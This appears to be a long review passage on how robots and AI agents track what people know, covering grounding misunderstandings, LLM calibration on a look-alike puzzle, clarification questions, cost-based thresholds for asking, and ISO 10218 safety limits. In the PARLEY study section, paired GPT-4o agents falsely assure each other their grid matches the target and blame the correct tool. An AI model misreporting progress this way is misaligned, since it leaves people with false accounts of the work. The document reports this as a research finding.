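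Suppose a person thinks there is a 60% chance that the robot has the right piece in mind. If the robot echoes her words, the chance stays at 60%, because the echo is equally likely whether or not the robot is right. If the robot instead describes its piece accurately and the description matches hers, the chance rises by Bayes' rule to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75% if the description would also fit half of the wrong pieces the robot might have picked, and to 100% if it would fit none of them. If the description does not match her piece, the chance falls to zero.

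### When agreement is only apparent

People also confirm each other's words without noticing that they mean different things. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, found an example in the recorded map conversations that they later used to test vision-language models. The giver's map had two landmarks labelled "vast meadow", and the follower's had only the upper one. When the giver mentioned a meadow, meaning the lower one, the follower asked "a vast meadow?" and the giver confirmed it. They agreed on the name but meant different places.

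The follower then said the meadow was "just below the blacksmiths and carpenters", which was true only of the upper one, and the giver went along with that. The location made clear which meadow they meant, since the name alone could not. Later, though, the giver mentioned the lower meadow again, and the follower could not work out where it was.

Silent misunderstandings like this were rare overall, but they affected 12.0% of references to landmarks that appeared twice on the giver's map, compared with 0.2% for landmarks that were the same on both maps. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-5 labelled the conversations, and a human check of 504 expressions found at least one labelling error in 5.6% of them. The difference is probably too large for such errors to explain.

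Abbaschian attributes such failures to one partner appearing to accept a description before both have identified the same object. Some of the vision-language models that Li and colleagues tested also overestimated common ground when reading these conversations.

*Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) describes the problem with four beliefs: which object the speaker means, which one the listener has picked, which one the speaker thinks the listener has picked, and which one the listener thinks the speaker means. In the silent case, the first two differ, but each partner believes that the other has the same object in mind. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 infer the last two beliefs for the same map conversations. Their program caught 65% of the misunderstandings in a test set when it used all four beliefs, compared with 26% without the last two. However, GPT-5 could use what the partners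 said later, such as a correction, and a robot in the middle of a conversation could not.

They also trained a language model to decide when to step in. Their two best versions reached an F1 of about 0.42, compared with 0.34 for a standard training method. But the untrained model scored 0.41 when given the same summary of beliefs, and a version that stepped in every time scored 0.60. F1 is therefore a poor guide to when a robot should check, because a robot that questioned every reference would catch all the misunderstandings but soon annoy its partner.

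### A puzzle with look-alike pieces

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) introduces a puzzle much like the one behind the partition. A helper sees a target pattern of four pieces but not the available pieces. A worker sees 24 pieces, many of them similar, but not the pattern. They exchange typed messages until they agree that the worker has finished. In half of the sessions, the helper also sees the worker's board.

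Forty people each played with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One player placed the pieces and the other, the helper, gave instructions, with the model taking whichever role the person didn't. Pairs matched the pattern more often when the helper could see the board. In earlier studies, human pairs made up for a hidden view by asking and correcting more, but these pairs did less of both when the helper could not see the board. In one exchange, a person placed a piece and asked "is that right?" The model, as helper, replied that it could not see the board and went on to the next instruction.

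Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, went back to the recordings to find out whether an AI worker can detect when it may have the wrong piece. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece in 53% of 554 placements. The researchers measured its confidence in two ways. The first was the token probability, which is the probability the model gave to the piece's number as it wrote out its move. For the second, they separately asked the model to divide the probability of being the right piece among all 24 pieces.

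The token probabilities and the stated beliefs were both scored with expected calibration error. This metric groups the placements by confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct placements, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The token probabilities averaged 97%, far above the success rate, and their calibration error was 0.44. The stated beliefs averaged 55%, with an error of 0.15.

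Most of that improvement came from lower confidence overall. When Poelitz and colleagues rescaled the token probabilities with a single constant, the error fell to 0.16. Good calibration also does not show which placements to check, since a model that reported 53% confidence every time would have a calibration error of zero. A more useful measure is how often a right placement gets higher confidence than a wrong one. This happened 65% of the time with the stated beliefs and 64% with the raw token probabilities, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison covers only GPT-4.1, because the newer models did not provide token probabilities.

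The researchers then replayed the recorded turns with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, changing either the instruction or the available pieces. The most detailed instruction gave the piece's number, colour and pattern, and the vaguest was "Place the next piece." From the most detailed instruction to the vaguest, errors rose from 0% to 77%, and the entropy of the stated beliefs rose from 1.9 to 4.0 bits, close to the maximum of 4.6 bits for 24 pieces.

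Look-alikes, by contrast, raised errors from 19% on a board with nothing similar to the target to 50% on a board with five look-alikes, but hardly changed the entropy. A model often switched its first choice to a look-alike and was nearly as sure of it as it had been of the right piece, rather than dividing its belief among the similar pieces. A worker like this would not detect the problem of the three pink pieces, because it would be confident about whichever one it picked.

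The models also seldom asked for clarification. When they saw the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were fairly well timed, coming on 22% of the turns where the recorded worker had picked the wrong piece and on 11% of those where the worker had picked the right one. GPT-5.5 is the newest of the three but asked less often than GPT-5, so newer models do not necessarily ask more. Information gain can help a robot choose a good question, but only after it has recognized that more than one object fits.

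### What a partner will accept

Poelitz and colleagues showed recorded turns to 210 people and asked them to respond as the helper. Participants saw the target pattern and the conversation up to one of the worker's replies. They rated how confident the worker sounded and how likely it was to have the right piece. Then they chose whether to carry on, tell the worker to change the piece, ask it to explain or give a more specific instruction. The worker had picked the wrong piece in about 64% of these turns. Each participant saw one of five versions:

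| What the participant received | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | How confident the AI sounded (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 85.5 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 85.7 |
| The same, with hedges aimed by the researchers | 74% | 36% | 58.5 |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 56.6 |
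| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 83.3 |

People who had only the original message could not tell right placements from wrong ones. With the description, people accepted fewer wrong placements without rejecting more of the right ones.

The hedges in the third row worked so well because the researchers knew which placements were wrong. They added an expression of doubt to about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones, so a hedge always meant an error. A robot cannot do this, because if it knew it had the wrong piece, it would pick another. The 36% is therefore what hedging could achieve if a robot hedged only when it was wrong.

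A robot could use the hedges in the fourth row, but they did not help in this study. The model's stated beliefs were no better than chance at distinguishing correct turns from errors. Of the 42 turns that received a hedge, 29 (69%) were errors. About 64% of all turns were errors, so choosing turns at random would have done almost as well.

People still took these hedges seriously. When the worker had the right piece but hedged, people accepted the piece 49% of the time, compared with 87% when they had only the description. When the worker had the wrong piece and did not hedge, they accepted it 62% of the time, compared with 56% with the description alone. Overall, people who saw these hedges were worse at telling right pieces from wrong ones than people who had only the description, but the difference was not statistically significant.

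The descriptions of the piece on the board were correct, but a robot's own descriptions might not be. If a person wants a clockwise spiral and the robot mistakes an anticlockwise one for it, the robot will report a clockwise spiral, and its description will match what she wants even though the piece does not.

Participants were also judging recordings, so the worker never responded to their choices and an unnecessary check had no consequences for them. The study shows which placements people say they would accept, but not whether they would have corrected the mistakes or how soon they would have tired of checking.

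The view of the board exposed errors about as well as the perfectly aimed hedges, and it did not require the AI to know when it was wrong. A robot can similarly let a person check its choice by holding up the object before putting it down, which works even if the robot has misidentified the object. If the person cannot see the object, the robot should name whatever distinguishes it from the other objects that fit her words. "Pink" is useless among three pink pieces, but "spiral" or "white edge" may be enough. The robot can choose these words much as it chooses a referring expression, except that it must rule out objects in its own view.

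### Asking before acting

An informative reply helps only if the speaker notices a mistake. The listener can also ask a question before acting, and Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, argue that this is decisive when one partner knows much more than the other. In their simulated rooms, a leader knew where everything was and a follower saw only what was within two metres. The follower had to get within a metre of an object such as an apple.

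The leader perceived the target in 35 of 100 episodes, but the pair succeeded in only 17. In one failure, the leader told the follower that the mug was to its left. The follower saw a cabinet there, moved left anyway and hit it. The follower asked an average of 2.00 questions in successful episodes and 0.99 in failed ones, while the leader gave about 25 instructions in both.

Baek and colleagues conclude that asking caused the successes. They describe a version in which the follower never asks, but their results table omits it. Instead, they compared episodes in which the follower happened to ask more with those in which it asked less, and these may also have differed in other ways. For example, a room with a clear landmark near the follower might prompt a question and also be easier to cross. The average for successes also comes from only 17 episodes and about 34 questions.

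A single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also played both leader and follower. Its prompt contained all the leader's information and an instruction not to let the follower use it. The model therefore generated the follower's questions with the answers already in its prompt, so they may not resemble the questions of a partner who lacks that information.

Poor communication explains at most part of the gap between 35 and 17, because these agents were also poor at navigating. Working alone, an agent with full sight reached the target only 16 times, and one with the follower's limited sight reached it 11 times.

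### Asking, sharing or both

*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of comparison that Baek and colleagues left out. Two agents sit on opposite sides of a table and sort four to six objects into four bins. Each can reach only its own side and the middle, and knows only some of the rules, for example that two objects belong in the same bin.

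The researchers trained small open models to play in four ways: asking for rules, volunteering them, doing both or doing neither. Agents in the asking version could still answer a partner's question. These are the results for Llama 3.1-8B, a model from 2024:

| What both agents could do | Games solved | Games solved with a program checking moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and volunteer | 58.7% | 89.3% |
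| Ask, and answer when asked | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| Volunteer only | 37.0% | 65.3% |
| Neither | 38.3% | 54.3% |
| Neither, and no written reasoning before each move | 84.7% | 94.3% |

The first four rows are better evidence for asking than anything in Baek and colleagues' study. Agents that could only volunteer rules did no better than silent ones before the program checked their moves, and 79% of what they volunteered was redundant. An agent that volunteers rules has to guess what its partner lacks, but one that asks can request the information it is missing.

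The last row shows that agents can also succeed without exchanging any information. These agents moved objects around by trial and error until the arrangement was right. That works in a game where a wrong move wastes one turn, but a robot that glues the wrong part into place may not get another try.

Partners also need compatible ways to exchange information. Even with the program checking moves, pairs solved only 41% of games when one agent could only volunteer rules and the other could only ask and answer questions. The second agent could share what it knew only when asked, and the first had no way to ask.

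The checking program needed no training. The model proposed four actions on each turn, and the program chose the first that was physically possible, did not repeat earlier messages and agreed with every rule the agent knew or could infer. This raised the success rate by roughly 10 to 40 percentage points in every version.

A similar check would stop a robot from reaching for something that is not there. It would not stop the robot from choosing the wrong pink piece, because putting that piece in the corner is possible and fits the instruction, and only the person knows that she meant another one.

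Thirty people also played with the best version of each agent, always with the checking program. They solved 92% of games with the agent that could ask questions and volunteer information and 91% with the silent one, taking about 19 steps per game with either. But the silent agent attempted almost twice as many placements that the game rejected (3.6 per game versus 1.9), and people found it the most confusing. Although it never answered, they sent it about three messages per game, as many as they sent the agent that could reply.

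### Using the answer

Checking also fails if the partners ignore what they learn from it. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) ran 400 conversations between pairs of agents using GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, across four tasks in which the partners had different views, tools or roles. The pairs succeeded in 60.5% of conversations. They did best at finding the differences between two pictures (80%) and worst when one agent described abstract tangram figures for the other to put in order (34%).

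Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o list the errors in each conversation, then grouped the 1,621 errors by type. About 35% were failures to verify progress. In one conversation, a tool reported that one difference remained between the agents' grid and the target. The agents confirmed to each other that their grid matched the target perfectly, and wrongly blamed the tool.

Another 21% of errors were failures to use feedback, such as resubmitting an answer that a tool had rejected. These errors were the clearest sign of failure, appearing in 79% of failed conversations and 22% of successful ones. Failures to verify were more common in successful conversations (89%) than in failed ones (70%). Hernandez and Wilson suggest that agents in successful conversations may have checked more often and so had more chances to make this mistake.

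They then added six instructions to both agents' prompts. One was to describe things by several distinguishing features and confirm that they understood each other before continuing. Another was never to resubmit an answer that had failed. The success rate rose to 70.5% in 200 new conversations, but it is unclear which instructions helped because the agents received all six together.

Pairs with the new instructions still failed the tangram task more than half the time. Newer models may need less help, since the GPT-5 pairs that Jones and colleagues tested made almost no mistakes with tangram figures after several rounds of practice.

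## What goes wrong when a robot misjudges what people know

A robot warns, asks or confirms only when its estimate of what the person knows gives it a reason to. If that estimate is wrong, the robot may skip one of these steps even though it could easily have taken it. The person also estimates what the robot can see, and she may be wrong too.

| Mistake | Likely result | What experiments with people have found |
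|---|---|---|
| The robot credits her with knowledge that she lacks | It leaves out a warning or describes an object too briefly | Listeners who hear terse wording often choose the wrong object |
| The robot overlooks something that she knows | It repeats what she knows, and she stops listening | People stopped paying attention to a robot that made random remarks |
| The robot thinks she is mistaken when she is right | It gives her false information | No direct test, but most people rejected a correction even when the robot was right |
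| She thinks the robot sees more than it does | She asks for an object outside its view | Without help, people misjudged what a robot could see about a third of the time |

These experiments could not measure injuries, because the objects were harmless and many of the robots existed only on a screen. None documents an accident that began with a misunderstood request or with a robot wrongly assuming that someone had noticed a danger. It is fairly safe to infer that the same mistakes could hurt someone if the object were a hot pan or a bottle of acid, but it is harder to establish how often this happens. To trace an injury to such a mistake, an investigator would need to know what the robot assumed the person knew, as well as what moved and what it hit.

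### When the robot assumes that she knows

In a harmless case, a robot salts the pasta water while a person is out of the room and doesn't tell her, so she may salt it again.

The robot can tell her about the salt or wait to add it until she is back and can watch. In *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami suggest that waiting may suit a noisy room, where listening takes more effort. When they let the robot delay actions only if this did not make the person wait, the share of computed plans with a spoken message fell from 72.6% to 68.1%.

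### In view but not noticed

If a robot waits to act until a person can see the action, she still has to notice it for the waiting to work. Belardinelli and Bolander (2023), in *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*, repeat the logician Rineke Verbrugge's warning that a robot in a rescue team of people and robots might wrongly assume a human teammate has paid attention to a danger.

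Suppose a firefighter is searching a room for survivors, and a cracked beam hangs in plain view above the door. A robot that judges what she knows by her line of sight will assume she knows about the beam and will not mention it. She may walk under it because she was looking for people and did not notice it.

The best-known evidence that people miss such things comes from a video by the psychologists Simons and Chabris. While viewers count how often the players in white pass a basketball, someone in a gorilla costume walks through the middle of the group, and about half of the viewers do not notice. Belardinelli and Bolander point out that people tend to overestimate how much they would notice, and often conclude that what they did not notice did not happen.

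Their logic has a symbol for this. The formula h_a(p) means that person a is paying attention to whether p is true, and B_a(p) means that she believes p. If g stands for "a gorilla crosses the scene", a viewer called Ann can be in this state:

B_a(h_a(g)) and not h_a(g)

The firefighter believes she is watching for anything like a gorilla, but she is not. If a robot asked whether she was keeping an eye out for hazards, she could sincerely answer "yes" and be wrong.

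Belardinelli and Bolander model an inattentive person's beliefs in two ways. In one, she keeps whatever beliefs she had before. In the other, she adopts a default, such as "there is no gorilla", even if she was unsure at first. The difference matters to a robot because a firefighter who is unsure about the ceiling may look up or ask, while one who has concluded that it is safe will do neither. The robot therefore can't take her not asking as evidence that she has seen the beam.

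The logic shows what follows from a person's attention, but a robot would still have to estimate what she is attending to from her gaze and her task. A rough estimate may be enough when the danger is serious. A trained firefighter may be far less likely to miss a beam than viewers of the gorilla video were to miss the gorilla, but even a 5% chance that she has missed it justifies a three-second warning.

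### When the robot assumes that she does not know

Even if each remark takes only a few seconds, a robot that mentions everything can make a person more likely to ignore a useful warning. Suppose the robot makes ten needless remarks, each three seconds long, and they leave the person 20% likely to ignore the next warning. If that warning would have saved her ten minutes, the chance that she ignores it wastes two minutes on average, four times the 30 seconds she spent listening.

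Favier and colleagues' robot does not correct a person's false beliefs if they do not affect the task. For example, it did not tell the person cooking pasta that it had cleaned the counter, because she did not need to know that to cook. Favier and colleagues write that redundant communication can annoy people, but they did not test this.

A robot with an outdated map may tell her that the cup is on the windowsill when she has since seen it in the bedroom, which is worse than repeating itself. It helps if she is sceptical in this case. But most people were also sceptical of the robot that tried to correct them about the swapped balls, and that robot was right, though they had little evidence to judge by. A robot could make it easier to tell whether it is right by giving its evidence. If it says that it last saw the cup on the windowsill at ten o'clock, she can compare this with her own later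 sighting.

### Whether people notice that a robot tracks their beliefs

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested how people react to robots that do or do not allow for a person's false belief. In their online study, a participant and an animated robot tidied a room that contained a ball and a teddy bear. After the participant had seen where the toys were, fog filled the scene and the program swapped them. The robot then asked whether it should pick up the toy on the left or the one on the right first.

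A person's answer depends on both her desire, meaning the toy she wants the robot to collect first, and her belief about where it is. The robot's model infers the two together with Bayes' rule:

P(belief, desire | action, observation) = P(action, observation | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire) ÷ P(action, observation)

The action is the robot's, and the observation is what the person can see. In a simplified example, the bear is on the right and the ball is on the left, but the robot is 90% sure that the person thinks the ball is on the right. It has no idea which toy she prefers. If she sends the robot to the right, there is a 90% chance that she wants the ball and a 10% chance that she wants the bear and thinks it is there. A robot that considered only the toys' real positions would conclude that she wanted the bear.

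To make these inferences, the model must predict what a robot would do for someone with each preference. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, over 10,000 practice runs in which the toys swapped places half the time. It treated collecting and delivering each toy as separate subtasks, and received extra reward for getting closer to the toy the person preferred. During the task, the model updated its estimate of the person's beliefs and desires at each step.

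The researchers demonstrated this in two simulated cases. In both, the person wanted the ball and sent the robot to where she thought it was. The robot found the bear, told her about the swap and asked what to do. In the first case she sent it to the other place, so the model updated its estimate of her beliefs to include the ball's true location. In the second she told it to take the toy in front of it, so the model kept her false belief in its estimate until she saw the bear. The researchers had set up the second case so that she did still hold the false belief, but a real person who said the same thing might have believed the robot and decided that the order did not matter.

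The participants each met one of four robots:

| What the robot took into account | What it did |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires | Said that someone seemed to have moved the toys, and asked whether to pick up this one or go to the other place |
| Beliefs only | Said that someone seemed to have swapped the toys, and picked up the one it had found |
| Desires only | Went where the participant had sent it and said that it was picking up the object she had suggested |
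| Neither | Went to the place she had not chosen and said that it was picking up the object |

The analysis covered 110 people. On seven-point scales, they rated how well they understood what the robot was doing, how well they could predict its next move, and how far it behaved as they expected. The researchers combined the ratings into one score:

transparency = 0.327 × understanding + 0.341 × prediction + 0.332 × expectation

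Both robots that took beliefs into account scored significantly higher than both that did not. Taking desires into account as well made no significant difference. (The paper prints the same test statistic for three of the four comparisons but gives different p-values, so at least two of these entries contain an error.)

The main evidence on false beliefs is participants' ratings of how much the robot had helped them understand the changes in the room. These ratings followed the same pattern. However, Angelopoulos and colleagues did not ask participants afterwards where they thought the toys had been, so the study does not directly show that anyone's false belief went away.

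The ratings were also very likely to differ because only the two robots that took beliefs into account mentioned the swap, using scripted explanations. A robot with no model of anyone's mind could have said "someone has moved the toys" whenever it found one in the wrong place, and it would probably have done just as well. The result is good evidence for telling people about a change that affects their request, but weaker evidence that the robot needs to infer their beliefs to do so.

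Trust did not increase with transparency as the researchers had predicted. The only significant difference was that people trusted the robot that considered only beliefs more than the one that considered neither. They did not trust the robot that also asked what to do next significantly more than the one that considered neither. Perhaps some people would rather have a robot continue the task than ask them again, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

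### When she thinks the robot can see more than it does

People have a field of view of more than 180 degrees, but the camera of Pepper, a humanoid robot, covers 54.4 degrees from side to side. At a distance of one metre, the camera's view is about a metre wide.

*Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by part of the team, in which a robot was organizing the middle of a table when someone asked, "Can you pass the cup?" The cup was at the far left, outside the robot's view. Participants assumed that the robot could see the cup, so they expected the robot to pass it and wanted an explanation when it did not. The robot could turn its head to search, but if it looked right first, the person might wonder why it was ignoring a cup that was plainly on the left. If a different cup had been in front of the robot,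 it might have passed that one instead.

The researchers tried to correct such assumptions before people made a request. Forty-one participants wore a headset that added virtual objects to their view of a Pepper robot. They needed tools and parts from a table to build a model aeroplane. For each one, they asked the robot to hand it over if they thought that it could see the object, and otherwise said that they would fetch it themselves. There were four ways of showing the limits of the robot's view:

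| What people saw | Right guesses | Time to decide | Confidence of those who were wrong (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 66% | 9.6 seconds | 5.6 |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 seconds | 5.5 |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 seconds | 5.3 |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.6 seconds | 6.5 |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 11.4 seconds | Only one person |

Marking the edges on the table worked best, probably because people did not have to work out where a line from the robot's eyes would land. The researchers suggest projecting these markings from overhead. The deeper sockets did surprisingly well and might be the most practical option, since a manufacturer could build them into the robot and nobody would need a headset.

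The percentages come from few guesses. Each person made one guess per version they saw, and only about 20 people saw each of the last two versions. The gap between 66% and 71% amounts to two people. Wang and colleagues also tested whether each version beat a coin toss, which does not show that it was better than no indicator. Everyone had practiced with the other versions before seeing the ones that reached the table, although nobody had told them whether their earlier guesses were right. The blocks on the table still look promising, with 19 of 20 guesses right.

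The panels were meant to block off what the robot could not see, but the headset made them partly transparent, and some people mistook them for beams coming out of the robot's eyes. These people concluded that the robot could see only what was inside the panels, when it could see only what was outside them. The four who guessed wrong were very confident, so a misleading indicator may be worse than no indicator.

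The scores count errors in both directions, so some wrong guesses may have come from people who thought the robot saw less than it did. That mistake usually does little harm, as when a person fetches a screwdriver that the robot could have handed her. The opposite mistake could be much more serious if she thinks the robot has seen her hand when it has not.

### Letting the stakes set the threshold

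A robot cannot avoid all of these mistakes, so it has to decide how much doubt to accept before it acts. That should depend on what happens if it is wrong:

expected loss from acting = chance of being wrong × cost of the mistake

Suppose the robot is 90% sure which object a person means, and a question costs 1 unit of her time and patience. If handing her the wrong mug costs 2, acting has an expected loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. This is less than the cost of the question, so the robot should hand over the mug. If handing her the wrong chemical costs 100, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the robot should ask. The general rule is to act only if

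confidence > 1 − cost of asking ÷ cost of the mistake

The threshold is therefore 50% for the mug and 99% for the chemical, assuming that her answer leaves no chance of error. If a 2% chance of error remained, the expected loss from asking about the chemical would be 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3, which is still much lower than 10.

KnowNo, the system that decides when to ask by looking at past requests, meets its target only on average over all requests. A designer who wants it to be right about chemicals 99% of the time would have to calibrate it only on requests for chemicals. The formula for its cutoff requires at least 99 such requests. With fewer, the robot could not rule out any option and would always have to ask.

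The rule also depends on the robot's confidence being accurate. In the puzzle with look-alike pieces, GPT-4.1's token probabilities averaged 97%, but it picked the right piece only 53% of the time. If a robot had those figures for every choice, and a question cost 1, this would happen:

| Mistake | Cost | Expected loss at 97% | Robot's decision | Expected loss at 53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over the wrong mug | 2 | 0.06 | Acts | 0.94 |
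| Glues the wrong part in place | 20 | 0.6 | Acts | 9.4 |
| Hands over the wrong chemical | 100 | 3 | Asks | 47 |

Acting is the right decision for the mug even at 53%, though only just. The robot still asks about the chemical because the loss from a mistake would be large enough to offset its overconfidence. Its overconfidence leads it to act when it should ask if the loss from a mistake is between about 2 and 33. If its confidence rose to 99.5% with no improvement in accuracy, it would hand over the chemical too, because it would calculate an expected loss of only 0.5.

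A robot also needs some way to judge how harmful a mistake would be. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025) argue that many robots carry out commands without considering safety and rely too much on their operators to judge it. This is especially a problem when the operator has a false belief. If a robot saw someone swap two bottles and the operator did not, the operator's confident "yes, that one" does not make it safe to hand over the bottle.

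Sheetz and colleagues, some of whom work at NASA, propose a way to find hazards that a robot's model of its task leaves out. One team, made up of a person and ChatGPT, writes down the possible states and actions. An opposing chatbot then challenges the model in three stages:

1. It lists what could happen after each action in each state.
2. It questions whether the conditions for each action really hold, and whether the action will have the expected effect.
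3. It asks wider questions, such as whether outside sources list other ways to fail.

The first team revises the model after each stage, and the process starts again. In a test on planning scientific work on Mars, the benefits levelled off after about six rounds. ChatGPT suggested the additions, but one of the researchers had to narrow them down to a few at each stage because ChatGPT was poor at turning them into usable changes. A robot could learn from a list like this that two similar bottles must never count as interchangeable, but someone would still have to choose the number 100.

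### Limits that do not depend on what she knows

Some safeguards work even if the robot is completely wrong about a person's beliefs. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) describes the two that robots in shared workspaces commonly use. Power and force limiting keeps any collision gentle. Speed and separation monitoring slows the robot as someone approaches, so it can stop before getting too close.

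The usual speed limit for the second method is

v_max = √(v² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v

where d is the distance between the robot and the person, C is the smallest distance allowed, v is her speed towards the robot, a is how hard the robot can brake and T is its reaction time. Parma and colleagues used 0.25 metres for C, 1.6 metres per second for v, 2.5 metres per second squared for a and 0.15 seconds for T. With these values, the robot may move towards her at 1.41 metres per second when she is 2 metres away and at 0.56 when she is 1 metre away. It has to stop at 0.49 metres, because she would cover 0.24 metres before it could react.

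The formula does not include what she has noticed or which object she wants. The robot still needs to know where she is, so Parma and colleagues used a camera and a radar sensor. The method also slows the work. In 15,000 seconds of simulation, a robot with the usual limit completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. A robot that predicted the person's movements from her acceleration, and could leave its path to avoid her, completed 994. But it strayed far from its path, which could surprise her or lead to a collision with something else. A third controller, which could also slow the robot down and had to keep it near the path, cut the average deviation by 63%.

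These methods are part of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces how they were added. A separate technical specification from 2016 was the first to give a full set of limits on force, pressure and speed for people and robots working together. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes most of that specification and puts more emphasis on foreseeable misuse.

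The second part of the standard (ISO, 2025), published in February 2025, covers complete robot workplaces. It sets requirements for separation monitoring and force limiting, with a binding annex on separation distance and an advisory annex on contact limits. It also calls for assessing the risk of contact between moving parts and people. Because an arm may be safe when it holds a sponge but not when it holds a knife, only a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, can qualify as collaborative. The standard therefore avoids the term "collaborative robot".

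None of the standard's clause headings concerns how a robot identifies the object someone has asked for. The standard applies only to industrial settings, which include laboratories but not homes or places where a robot serves the public, so it excludes most of the kitchens and living rooms in research on shared beliefs. It also does not cover hazards from loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids or molten metal.

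A laboratory robot could stay within every limit on speed, force and distance and still hand someone the wrong chemical. A safeguard against this has to check the object. For example, the robot could scan the bottle's barcode and compare it with the name in the request before letting go. This would catch a bottle the robot had misidentified, whatever it believed about the person. It would not help if the person had asked for the wrong chemical because they did not know the experiment had changed.
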